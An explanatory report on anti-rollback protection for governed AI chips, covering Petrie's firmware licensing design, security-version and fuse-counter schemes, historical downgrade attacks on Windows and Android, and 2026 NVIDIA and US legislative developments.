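# Anti-Rollback Protection and the Ability to Undo a Faulty Policy Update on AI Chips

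## Why AI chips might refuse old versions of their own rules

Anti-rollback protection makes a device refuse software older than a set version, even if the manufacturer issued that software. Phones, game consoles, servers and many other devices have it. Manufacturers added it because old software has security holes that attackers know about, and an attacker who can reinstall the old software can exploit them again. Security engineers call this a *downgrade attack*.

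Anti-rollback protection also matters to a group of proposals for governing artificial intelligence. Under these proposals, an AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, would enforce rules on its own operator. For example, it might work only for an approved owner, or only for a limited amount of computing. Such a device is a *governed AI chip*, and the rules it enforces are its *policy*. Regulators change their minds and programmers find mistakes, so the manufacturer has to be able to send out a new policy after the chip has left the factory. The old policy still exists as a genuine file that the chip used to accept, and an operator who dislikes the new rules has good reason to reinstall it.

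A chip that refuses old versions blocks that route, but it also blocks the usual fix for a bad update. A *faulty update* is correctly signed and properly authorised but does something its developers did not intend. On an ordinary computer, the quickest fix is to reinstall the version that worked.

### A chip that stops without a licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes one governed chip in step-by-step detail. The design builds on Offline Licensing, an idea from two January 2024 reports. Petrie looks for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to *firmware*, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Such an update could reach chips already sold as well as new ones.

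The design relies on a licence, a small file signed by a regulator. It contains one chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

1. At start-up, or when the current allowance runs out, the chip searches its permanent memory for an unused licence.
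2. It tests what it finds. The identity number must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than that of any licence used before, the allowance must be a reasonable quantity (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key, a copy of which sits inside the firmware.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests a licence and does no computing.
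4. If one passes, the chip records its number as used, adds its allowance to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The regulator can therefore stop a chip by no longer issuing licences for it. This works without remote access or a network connection, because an owner could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. In return, Petrie accepts the inconvenience that a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power.

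In Petrie's design, the regulator signs licences and the chip manufacturer signs the firmware. The firmware holds the policy: which unit of use to meter, how large an allowance counts as reasonable, and whose key to trust. A policy update is therefore a new firmware release. Petrie expects to need at least one, because metering clock cycles can do little more than switch a chip on or off, and finer controls would come in a later release.

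### Signatures, security versions and fuses

The mechanism fails if the owner can load other firmware. The standard defence is *secure boot*. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against the matching public key before running the firmware. Altered firmware fails the check, so an owner cannot remove the licence test by editing the firmware.

An owner can, however, load firmware from before the licence test existed. It passes the signature check because the manufacturer signed it and nobody has altered it since. A signature shows who issued a file and that its contents are intact, but not whether the issuer still wants anyone to run it. It stays valid for as long as the chip trusts the key.

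The remedy is a number that the chip can compare. Each signed release carries a *security version*, and the chip stores a *minimum version*, the lowest security version it will accept. With *s* for the first and *m* for the second, the rule is:

accept the release if its signature is valid and *s* ≥ *m*.

The security version is separate from the ordinary release number. A manufacturer may publish ten releases in a year, numbered 2.0 to 2.9, and give them all the same security version because nothing in the earlier ones is dangerous. It increases the security version only when it wants to be able to make older releases unusable. Those releases still work on a given chip until the minimum security version stored on it goes up. *Raising the minimum* permanently blocks that chip from running any release with a lower security version.

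A chip can permanently refuse old versions of its rules only if its owner cannot lower the minimum version number it accepts. Chips commonly store this number in *fuses*, on-chip bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so with a suitable encoding the number can rise but not fall. Petrie calls the result a ratchet. The manufacturer would advance it in the factory on new chips, and owners of chips already sold would be asked to advance it when they first install the licensing firmware.

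Petrie would check that request by *attestation*, a statement signed by the chip about which version it is running. Petrie also wants the statement to include the chip's stored minimum version, because a chip can run the newest firmware while its minimum still permits the oldest. The owner could then send an accurate statement and downgrade afterward.

Anti-rollback protection still leaves two gaps. First, an owner who never installs an update never raises the chip's minimum security version. Petrie suggests pressing owners to update through a legal duty, the loss of the warranty, or the loss of favourable treatment when applying to buy more chips under US export rules. Second, a chip that has not been updated can still accept a newer release with a known vulnerability. Suppose a chip's minimum is 2, and the manufacturer publishes a release with security version 3 that has a vulnerability,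 which it later fixes in version 4. The owner can still install version 3 years later, because 3 is above the chip's minimum. Petrie therefore advises testing each release thoroughly before publishing it, since the protection blocks a flawed release only on chips whose minimum has been raised past it.

Licences have the same weakness as firmware. An owner could copy the memory that lists used licences, use a licence, and then restore the copy, making the licence look unused. Petrie proposes a one-way counter in fuses for this record too, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, so each licence would have to last a long time. A chip without spare secure memory could instead send the regulator a new request containing random data each time it starts, and wait for a signed reply.

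### One file, wanted for opposite reasons

An invented example based on the parts of Petrie's design shows the trouble with refusing old versions. A manufacturer publishes four releases. The first has no licence test, and the second adds one. The third makes the chip a little faster but leaves the rules alone. The regulator then begins to worry that owners are hoarding licences to use after it stops issuing them. The fourth release therefore cuts the largest allowance a chip will accept from 10^15 cycles to 10^14, or from nearly eight days to about eighteen and a half hours, which makes the old, larger licences useless. But someone has also pasted the wrong regulator's key into the fourth release by mistake.

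| Release | Policy | Security version | If the minimum is 2 | If the minimum is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No licence test | 1 | Refused | Refused |
| 2.0 | Licences of up to 10^15 cycles | 2 | Accepted | Refused |
| 2.1 | Same as 2.0, runs faster | 2 | Accepted | Refused |
| 3.0 | Licences of up to 10^14 cycles, wrong key by mistake | 3 | Accepted | Accepted |

Every chip that installs release 3.0 restarts and then does no computing, because no genuine licence matches the key. If the minimum went up to 3 during installation, release 3.0 is now the only one of the four that the chip will run. The owner then has to wait while the manufacturer finds the mistake, corrects it, tests the correction and signs it, which is an expensive outage for a company with thousands of chips.

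If the minimum stayed at 2, the owner can reinstall release 2.1 and resume work the same day, but so can the hoarder. Release 2.1 has the right key but also the old ceiling, so the large licences work again on any chip that has not since used a higher-numbered licence. The honest owner and the hoarder install the same validly signed file, and the chip then behaves identically for both.

Phones pose a milder version of this problem. The old version of a phone's software has a known bug, and the manufacturer can usually restore whatever the owner liked about that version without bringing back the bug. Most phone owners also don't want to run software with a security hole, so the refusal protects them, mainly against thieves and spies. A governed chip may have bugs of that sort too. But its old version may have no bug at all and simply have looser rules, and the refusal is aimed at the owner,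 who has physical access to the chip and perhaps thousands more like it.

In the example, the manufacturer could correct the wrong key while keeping the lower ceiling. But the ceiling itself could be the mistake, if eighteen hours is too short for legitimate work and chips keep halting in the middle of jobs. The only fix would then be to loosen the rule, which would help honest operators but also give evaders what they want.

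An authorised return to earlier behaviour is a *reversion*. A chip that cannot distinguish a reversion from a downgrade attack will either permit both or refuse both. The only two things that distinguish them are timing and authorisation, meaning whether somebody entitled to permit the return has done so. In the days after an update, reports of faults are still coming in and many operators may have good reason to go back. A year later, the new version has been shown to work, and most people who still want the old one want it for its rules. A manufacturer can therefore allow returns for a while and then raise the minimum version, but evaders can also use the old rules during that time.

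Anti-rollback protection conflicts with undoing a faulty update only when the update is too strict. If the update is too loose, for example because it accepts forged licences, the regulator wants to remove it and the evader wants to keep it. The fix is to issue a new release and then raise the minimum version the chip accepts, so that anti-rollback protection blocks the loose one.

### Chips, makers and laws in late 2026

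At least one widely used AI chip already has the hardware for rollback protection. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU, describes a separate security device that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start, and lists rollback protection among the device's functions. Petrie infers from this that the H100 must have secure memory for storing a minimum version. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on one sentence in a sales document, and Petrie could not tell how much of the memory was free for recording licences.

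More recent evidence on the same generation of chips, which NVIDIA calls Hopper, comes from the company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. It lists the firmware and driver versions that work with NVIDIA's features for protecting data while a GPU processes it. NVIDIA notes there that, for customers using these features on multi-GPU Hopper boards, rolling back from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This may mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it. Another note describes the kind of fault that could make a customer want to undo an update. In one operating mode, version 1.6.0 can make a GPU drop off the server's internal connection during start-up, and NVIDIA tells customers to use 1.7.0 in that mode.

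Less public information is available about newer chips. NVIDIA's (2025) datasheet for a server card in its next generation, Blackwell, lists secure boot with a root of trust, the fixed component that starts the chain of signature checks. Secure boot without a minimum version would accept any old signed release, so this entry does not establish whether the card has rollback protection. In 2024, Petrie found public documentation on the security features of AI chips "quite limited", and it is sensible to treat rollback protection on accelerators from AMD, Google and Intel as unknown rather than missing.

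NVIDIA says its chips do not use this hardware to enforce rules on the operator. In an August 2025 statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such a switch gives hackers a way in. Petrie's published design would not be a secret backdoor, but the argument still partly applies to it, since anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look genuine. NVIDIA has restricted its customers before, however. Petrie points to the limits on cryptocurrency mining it introduced in 2021, and thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build, because a licence test does not have to identify what kind of job the chip is doing.

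NVIDIA does offer monitoring through its Fleet Intelligence service, which collects data from GPUs using a program installed on the server that houses them. When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that the program could not change how a GPU is configured. The finished service, which NVIDIA described in May 2026, includes attestation on Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper. The GPU signs measurements of its own firmware, and an NVIDIA server compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This resembles the reporting half of Petrie's scheme, but it involves no licence and does not halt the GPU.

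Fleet Intelligence has since become less voluntary. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to run the service as a check against smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for firms that fail to comply. This is a usage rule of sorts, but a supplier imposes it on its customers, and the chip does not enforce it.

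American law is moving towards mandatory mechanisms for AI chips, though not yet towards licences. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

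*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, quotes the bill text that a House committee passed in March 2026. The text defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits, so the mechanism need not be on the chip. The requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, and the text also calls for reports of attempts to disable or circumvent a mechanism. If the Commerce Department chose a firmware mechanism, reinstalling firmware from before it existed would be an obvious way to try to circumvent it, and the department would then need chips that refuse the older release.

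Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips and cosponsors the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than the act does. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The act includes the tracking he wanted but would not stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a check before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Of the American measures under discussion, this bill comes closest to Petrie's design. In 2024 Petrie, who had not seen the internal design of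 any of the chips concerned, guessed that a firmware-only prototype would take about three months to build and a sturdier version about six.

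## Deciding which earlier versions a chip must refuse

A manufacturer that can block old releases has to choose which ones to block. The choice depends on who would run an old version and why, because a minimum version stops some of these people but not others.

### Who runs old versions

An outsider may install an old version on somebody else's device. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, guidance from a certification scheme for internet-connected devices, explains that attackers will typically try to undo updates first, because exploiting a well-known flaw in old firmware is much easier than finding a new flaw in current firmware. In a data centre, the outsider might be someone trying to steal the AI model on a server, or a customer renting the chip. In either case, the owner wants the chip to refuse the old version as much as the manufacturer does.

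An operator may also install an update, perhaps only to show an inspector the new version number, and later go back to the old version. The attacker is then the operator, who has full control of the server and plenty of time.

Other operators never install the update. They need no technical skill, and the old version simply stays on the chip.

Once a chip's minimum version has risen, neither an outsider nor the operator can restore a release below it. But the minimum cannot make a chip install a newer release.

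The easiest way to avoid a new rule on a governed chip is to decline the update. A minimum version therefore needs a second mechanism that makes old rules expire.

Three linked papers from 2025 propose such mechanisms for a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a dedicated processor controls whether an AI accelerator may run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that each periodic licence could specify a minimum version. The accelerator would stop if it ran too long without a licence or if the licence required a newer version than the one installed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes giving each update a limited lifetime, perhaps short for the earliest firmware and longer once the firmware is stable. It also mentions a looser alternative in which owners attest to the version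 they run and face some form of retaliation if they fall behind.

These mechanisms work only on chips that already have them. The operator of a chip sold earlier can avoid Petrie's licence test by not installing it, whichever security version is chosen.

The designer also has to decide what a chip does when its licence or rules expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "baseline rulesets", simple and fairly restrictive rules that a chip could revert to. *Technical Options* considers a fallback that nobody can revoke and that slows the accelerator without stopping it. If the fallback has a security flaw, though, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation. Such a fallback is an exception to anti-rollback protection because every chip must accept this old version permanently, which would give evaders a strong reason to study it.

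### What attackers have gained from old versions

The best-known recent demonstration is *Windows Downdate* (2024) by Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach. He restored old, flawed versions of core Windows components on fully updated computers and disabled a feature that isolates sensitive data from the rest of the system. According to the entry for *CVE-2024-21302* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, Microsoft released an optional blocking policy in August 2024, patched the update process that October, and finished its fixes for all supported versions of Windows in July 2025.

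Criminals had already used the idea in 2023, when the BlackLotus malware, which SafeBreach cites, replaced a Windows start-up component with an older, vulnerable version. In the 2024 case, exploiting the flaw that Microsoft took longest to fix required administrator privileges. An outside attacker has to obtain these first, but the operator of a governed chip already has them.

*Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) examined the *trusted applications* in the firmware of 51 Android phone models from five makers. These are small signed programs that handle fingerprints, payment keys and copy-protected video in an isolated part of the phone. On 29 of the models, the newest firmware would still load at least one outdated trusted application with a publicly known flaw, and the study found 265 such cases in all. Samsung replied that it protects models released after the Galaxy S22 but cannot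 extend the protection to the older phones in the report. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip designer MediaTek had not replied when the paper appeared.

On a fully updated Galaxy S10, the researchers loaded seven old, flawed applications, but the phone refused another because Samsung had increased its counter. Of the five makers in the sample, only Samsung used the counters at all, and some phones ran systems whose application format had no counter. Google, which was outside the sample, left the counters unused on its older phones so that owners could install any earlier firmware. The abstract of CCC's *Not To Be Trusted*, a later talk at a hacker conference, still describes missing rollback protection as widespread on Android.

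Microsoft and Samsung both found it hard to make products already in use refuse older software. Microsoft said it needed rigorous testing because it had so many files to block, according to SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations*. Samsung said its fix needed a huge update that included internal infrastructure. Before the first governed chip ships, its designers should therefore make sure it can refuse old versions of every piece of software that enforces the rules, because they may not be able to add this protection to chips already sold.

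Chip makers should also plan for software they withdraw. Samsung shipped two trusted applications with the first Galaxy S21 firmware and dropped them from later versions, but it never increased their anti-rollback counters, so a fully updated phone could still load the old copies. Likewise, if a chip maker replaces one licence checker with another, leaving the old one out of new releases does not stop operators from loading copies they have kept.

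These cases show that old signed software remains useful to attackers for years and that manufacturers often fail to block it. None of them involves an operator escaping a rule about AI, so they do not show how many operators of governed chips would reinstall an earlier version.

### Which releases should increase the security version

*Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design note by Arm's Tamas Ban on open-source firmware for small devices, requires developers to increase the security counter when a release fixes a security flaw. They need not increase it for other releases.

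Ban also allows a simpler scheme in which the ordinary release number serves as the security version, so each release lets a chip refuse all earlier ones. The manufacturer then doesn't have to classify its releases, but a chip that always raised its minimum to match the latest release would be unable to return to an earlier one after any update, even one that only made the chip faster.

To apply Ban's rule to a governed chip, the manufacturer should ask what somebody could do with the old release that the new one prevents.

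- **Nothing of consequence.** The new release runs faster, supports a new server or fixes a crash. The security version stays the same. It also stays the same when the old release wrongly rejected genuine licences, because nobody can evade a rule by bringing that fault back.
- **Break the chip's protection.** The old release lets someone load altered firmware, forge a licence, reset the usage meter or read another customer's data. The security version goes up.
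- **Follow looser rules.** The old release works as its developers intended, but the regulator has since tightened the policy. Whether the security version should go up is disputed.

It will sometimes be hard to tell at release whether an update fixes a security flaw. A programmer may fix what looks like a harmless crash and learn months later that attackers can exploit the bug. The manufacturer can then publish another release with a higher security version, even if nothing else has changed.

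Increasing a counter can also show attackers which application had a flaw. Samsung fixed a critical flaw in the Galaxy A10's video-protection application and increased its counter, but never did so on the S10, A40 and S20, which ran the same code. Anyone comparing the A10's firmware versions could tell which application was worth studying, and the old copy still worked on the other three models. Busch and colleagues advise makers to fix a flaw, increase the counter and distribute both to all affected products together before disclosing the flaw. When makers did increase a counter to block a flawed application, the update arrived on average 99 days after the flaw became public. A company that shares firmware code across several AI accelerators would face the same problem, and should increase the security version on all of them at once.

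Refusing an old version can also break something that worked. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) warns that blocking vulnerable third-party drivers may stop some backup programs from opening disk images. A manufacturer can limit this harm by putting as little as possible into a release that increases the security version. If a release contains one fix and no new features, operators have less reason to return to the previous one.

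### When an update only tightens the rules

Petrie's proposal supports raising the security version when rules tighten. Petrie would raise the chip's minimum for the release that first adds a licence test, even though that release fixes no security bug. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to later restrictions, because a lower limit binds only operators who choose to comply if the old release remains available. For the regulator, a looser old rule has the same effect as an exploitable bug, since each lets an operator do what the current release forbids.

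The argument against making a chip refuse earlier versions after a rule change is that such updates are especially likely to need reversing. A programmer can demonstrate that a chip accepts forged licences, and no honest operator wants that behaviour back. A new limit is a judgement that nobody can prove right in the same way, and the regulator may learn within a month that it stops legitimate work.

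Permanent refusal may also discourage people from updating. In January 2026, Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported that new software for OnePlus phones permanently blocked downgrades and older custom systems, which enthusiasts install in place of the maker's own. It advised readers who install such systems to avoid three builds. 9to5Google carried a warning that trying to downgrade would disable the phone and that existing tools could not repair it. Eight days after the first report, OnePlus said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would restore them in its next regular update, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026).

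The operator of a governed chip may stay on the old release, as those enthusiasts did, which is the one form of evasion that a minimum version cannot stop. Phone enthusiasts are a small and unusual group, though, and an operator whose chip needs regular licences would be less free to delay updating.

On ordinary devices, the owner can often decide whether to block earlier versions. PSA Certified quotes the US standards agency NIST as saying that some organisations want to be able to go back if an update disrupts critical applications, while others prefer to eliminate the risk of returning to a vulnerable version. Microsoft offered both options after Windows Downdate. Its *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes a default protection that still lets a computer start after its owner uninstalls the update. Administrators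 who want stronger protection can apply a policy that locks itself to the machine, after which they cannot return to an earlier state unless they turn off secure boot.

A regulator cannot offer operators that choice. A customer who picks Microsoft's weaker setting bears most of the risk, but when the operator of a governed chip picks the weaker setting, the operator gains looser rules and the public bears the risk. PSA Certified's position that going back should be possible for recovery, but only with authorisation, suits governed chips better.

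Most objections to raising a release's security version concern losing, from the first day, the ability to return to the earlier release. Whether that happens depends on how the chip raises its minimum version. Some devices raise it automatically once a new release is installed and passes a health check, so a higher security version commits the manufacturer to refusing the old rules almost at once. On those devices, I would raise the security version only for changes that an operator could defeat entirely by going back, such as the first licence test.

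On other chips, raising the minimum security version is a separate step that the manufacturer can delay, so a tighter policy should normally get a new security version. Operators can still go back to the old rules until the manufacturer raises the minimum, which it can do once the new rules have proved workable. If the tighter policy keeps the old number, the manufacturer has to publish another release before it can refuse the old rules.

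### Five releases in a row

The following invented example applies the rule to five releases. A single security version number covers both the code and the policy. Soon after the manufacturer publishes a higher number, it raises the minimum number each updated chip will accept.

| Release | What changes | Increase the security version? | Security version | Earlier releases that an updated chip can still run |
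|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point, with a licence test | – | 1 | None |
| B | Runs faster | No | 1 | A |
| C | Stops the chip accepting forged licences, as A and B did | Yes | 2 | None |
| D | Cuts the largest allowance per licence and rewrites the usage meter | Disputed | 2 or 3 | C if the number is 2; none if it is 3 |
| E | Closes a hole in D's new meter | Yes | 3 or 4 | None |

If release B causes trouble, an operator can reinstall A and lose only some speed. Once a chip has installed release C, it refuses both A and B, because either would let it accept forged licences. An operator who has trouble with C must wait for a corrected release, so the manufacturer should build C by adding only the licence fix to B.

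Release D changes both a rule, by lowering the allowance, and code, by replacing the meter. If D keeps security version 2, operators can return to C for either the old meter or the larger allowance. Giving D security version 3 stops them from regaining the larger allowance, but it also stops honest operators from going back to C's meter if a fault in the new one keeps them from working.

Release E then ends the policy dispute as a side effect. Only D has the hole, but to refuse D the manufacturer must set the minimum above D's security version. That also blocks C, because a chip refuses every release below the minimum. Even if the regulator had decided to leave C available, the old allowance would now be gone unless the manufacturer published it again in a new release.

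The manufacturer could block D and still allow C by keeping a list of forbidden releases, as Microsoft does with particular drivers. But the list would need its own protection against rollback, since an operator who restored an earlier copy of it could run D again.

Separate security versions for firmware and policy would also help. Ban recommends a separate counter for each piece of software that the manufacturer can update independently, and the phones with counters in Busch and colleagues' study keep them for individual applications. A governed chip could keep its usage rules in their own signed file. Lowering the allowance would then raise only the policy's security version, and fixing the flaw in the meter would raise only the firmware's. An operator running E could still load C's policy file until the manufacturer raised the policy minimum, and the regulator could decide about the allowance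 on its merits.

Splitting the two creates more combinations to test. Microsoft warns that its locking policy and the Windows components it covers must come from the same release, or the computer may not start. In the example, the firmware from C and D could each run with either policy file, which makes four combinations. The manufacturer shipped only two of these, so it would have to test the other two or have each policy file list the firmware versions it works with.

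None of the refusals in the table affects a chip that stayed on B throughout, since its minimum is still 1.

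## Storing the minimum version so that it cannot be lowered

In the five-release example, every refusal depends on the minimum version stored in each chip. If an operator can lower that number, release A will run again and accept forged licences. The number must survive a loss of power, and the operator must not be able to lower it or restore an earlier copy.

Ordinary flash memory on the circuit board cannot keep the minimum version from being lowered, because an operator can restore an old copy of its contents, as with Petrie's list of used licences. Encrypting and signing the contents does not prevent this, since the chip also encrypted and signed the old copy, which therefore still passes its checks. At least part of the record must be stored where the operator cannot rewrite it.

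### Places to keep the number

Fuses sit on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so an operator cannot replace them without replacing the whole chip. They keep their value without power. But each increase in the minimum version permanently uses up at least one fuse, and the manufacturer must decide how many to include before it makes the chip.

On-chip flash is rewritable, so the stored minimum version can physically be lowered. A hardware lock prevents this by letting only the start-up code write to that region, but the protection fails if the start-up code has an exploitable bug. Flash allows far more updates than fuses do. However, manufacturers rarely build it into processors made on the most advanced processes, so using it with an AI accelerator would probably require a small companion controller.

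Some external flash parts have a replay-protected block, a feature of the eMMC storage standard since version 4.4. The flash part and the processor share a secret key, which the factory sets once. The flash part accepts a write only if it carries a code computed from that key and the current value of a write counter. The counter increases with each write, so the flash part rejects an old write command that an operator has recorded and sent again.

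A separate security chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many PCs and servers, has its own counters and a small amount of protected memory.

The minimum version can also be stored off the machine. In a research system called ROTE, servers store counters for one another. A governed chip could likewise fetch its minimum version from the regulator's server each time it starts, but then it could not start without a connection or after the regulator shut the server down.

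*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), which presents a design for protecting the stored data of cloud applications, collects figures for several of these counters. The table combines those figures with each option's weak point when the attacker owns the circuit board.

| Where the number sits | Changes before it wears out or fills up | Time per change | Weak point if the attacker owns the board |
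|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip fuses | At most one per fuse | Varies | The code that reads the fuses |
| Protected on-chip flash | Varies | Varies | The code allowed to write to it |
| Replay-protected flash block | About 4.3 billion | About 20 ms | The secret key, and the link to the processor |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | The link to the processor |
| Group of four servers (ROTE) | No limit | 1–3 ms | The network connection |

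The weak points matter more for a governed chip than for the uses these researchers had in mind. Hartono and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the counter. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, a design that pairs protected software with a TPM, exclude attackers capable of sophisticated hardware attacks, such as physically reading memory. The operator of a governed chip physically has the board and can spend as long as necessary attacking it. The operator can also delay messages between the processor and the counter, so the chip has to stop when the counter does not answer, as Hartono and colleagues' software does after a time limit.

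The server's main processor may not provide a trusted counter either. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues note in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that early versions of Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive software, included trusted counters, but that most newer equivalents, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, do not.

The right choice of storage depends heavily on how often the number changes. A minimum version may rise a few times a year, but the record of used licences in Petrie's design changes with every licence. If each licence lasted just under eight days, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in about two years. A TPM that can take 300,000 writes could record the same licences for more than 6,000 years. Fuses therefore suit the minimum version, and a rewritable counter suits the licences, although the counter has weaker physical protection.

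### Counting in bits that never go back

An ordinary binary number does not work in fuses, because counting upward in binary often means changing a 1 back to a 0.

| Minimum version | Binary | One fuse per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0000 |
| 1 | 001 | 0001 |
| 2 | 010 | 0011 |
| 3 | 011 | 0111 |
| 4 | 100 | 1111 |

To go from 1 (001) to 2 (010), the chip would have to clear the last bit. A burned fuse cannot be cleared, so burning the middle bit gives 011, or 3, instead. The next possible value is 111, or 7, which fills the field. The three fuses have allowed three raises, to 1, 3 and 7, skipping the values in between.

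If the chip instead burns one more fuse at each step and counts the burned ones, it can reach every value in turn, so *n* fuses allow *n* raises. No encoding allows more, because every raise must burn at least one new fuse.

Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter*, a page from the chip manufacturer's documentation, describes such a counter with 255 fuses. The hardware converts the pattern of burned fuses into an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, which the firmware can read but not write. Eight binary fuses could represent the same 256 values, but they would allow only eight raises. The page also shows what the hardware reads from an incorrectly programmed pattern. A designer has to decide this in advance because a gap in the row is ambiguous. If fuses 1, 2 and 5 are burned, the minimum could be 3 (the number of burned fuses) or 5 (the position of the highest one).

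Fuses sometimes fail to burn, or burn weakly and later read as 0. Either fault leaves the count too low, so the chip would accept a release that it should refuse. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for an open security design called Caliptra, therefore recommends storing each step in three fuses and reading the step as 1 if any of the three reads 1.

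Error-correcting codes, the usual protection for stored data, do not work here because they add check bits that depend on the data, and when the data changes, some check bits have to go from 1 back to 0.

Another option is to take a majority vote of the three fuses. Suppose each fuse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to burn, independently of the others. The any-of-three rule misreads a step only if all three fail, about once in a billion steps. A majority vote misreads it if at least two fail, about three times in a million.

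The any-of-three rule is worse at handling a fuse that flips to 1 by itself, since one such fuse is enough to raise the minimum by mistake, and the chip may then refuse the release it is running. CHIPS Alliance accepts this risk because fuses are far more likely to stick at 0 than to flip to 1.

If the power fails during a burn, the count can only stay where it was or stop partway to its target. A chip going from 2 to 5 might stop at 3, and CHIPS Alliance specifies that it finishes the burn at the next start. An implementer should check how the chip decides that a burn is incomplete. If only one of a step's three fuses burned before the power failed, the step reads as 1. A chip that checks only this combined reading will not burn the other two, and that step will depend on a single fuse.

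### How long the steps last

In CHIPS Alliance's example configuration, each counter has a 32-bit field and eight steps. Each step is stored three times, so the counter uses 24 of the 32 fuses. The table compares this layout with two larger ones.

| Layout | Steps | Life at one raise a quarter | Life at one raise a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, tripled, in a 32-bit field | 8 | 2 years | 8 years |
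| The same 32-bit field, one fuse per step | 32 | 8 years | 32 years |
| Microchip's 255-fuse counter | 255 | About 64 years | 255 years |

The figures assume that the minimum version rises by one each time. If it rises from 2 to 5, the chip burns three steps at once.

CHIPS Alliance expects chips rarely to run out of steps, because a manufacturer can increase a release's security version without raising the minimum. This helps little when there are only eight steps. For the counters that protect individual components, the specification also requires the release's own security version to fit within the field, so the eighth security version is the last one. Each increase in the security version therefore uses up a step, whether or not the manufacturer raises the minimum. In the five-release example, the security version had already reached 3 or 4.

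When the steps run out, the chip goes on enforcing the highest minimum but can never raise it again. Every later release must carry the same security version, 8 in this example. If one of those releases accepts forged licences, the corrected release will also be version 8, so an operator can always reinstall the faulty one. If the chip has a second signing key and a way to retire the first, the manufacturer can still block all the releases signed with the old key at once. Otherwise, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

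Adding fuses is the simplest solution, but a chip has several pieces of firmware to protect, and the separate firmware and policy counters that Section 2 recommends need separate fuse fields. Caliptra lets several components share a counter to save space. Those components then have the same minimum version, so raising it to enforce stricter usage rules would also block older versions of every other component that shares the counter.

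Caliptra makes an exception to its version checks that would be unacceptable on a governed chip. If a component has no counter, the chip skips that component's individual version check and logs a warning, so that new components can ship without breaking start-up. A licence checker added later without a counter would have only the protection that covers the whole firmware bundle.

A fuse can also switch off rollback protection entirely, for development and manufacturing. CHIPS Alliance says manufacturers must never burn it on production devices. On a governed chip, an operator who found a way to burn it could run versions below the minimum without having to lower it.

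### What console makers count

Game consoles are a better guide to governed chips than cloud servers, because the manufacturer wants to stop the owner, who has the device at home. They also show how quickly a manufacturer uses up fuses.

The Nintendo Switch runs on NVIDIA's Tegra X1 processor. Each version of the console's system software has an expected number of burned fuses. According to *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, the console fails to start if more fuses than that are burned. If fewer are burned, it burns the missing ones and continues.

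Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a wiki page kept by people who study the Nintendo Switch, lists the number of burnt fuses expected for each system version. For version 1.0.0, the expected number is one on retail consoles and zero on other units. For version 21.0.0, it is 22 on retail consoles but only one on development units, so Nintendo's developers can move between versions far more freely than its customers can. A maker of governed chips would want similar test units and would have to keep them away from operators.

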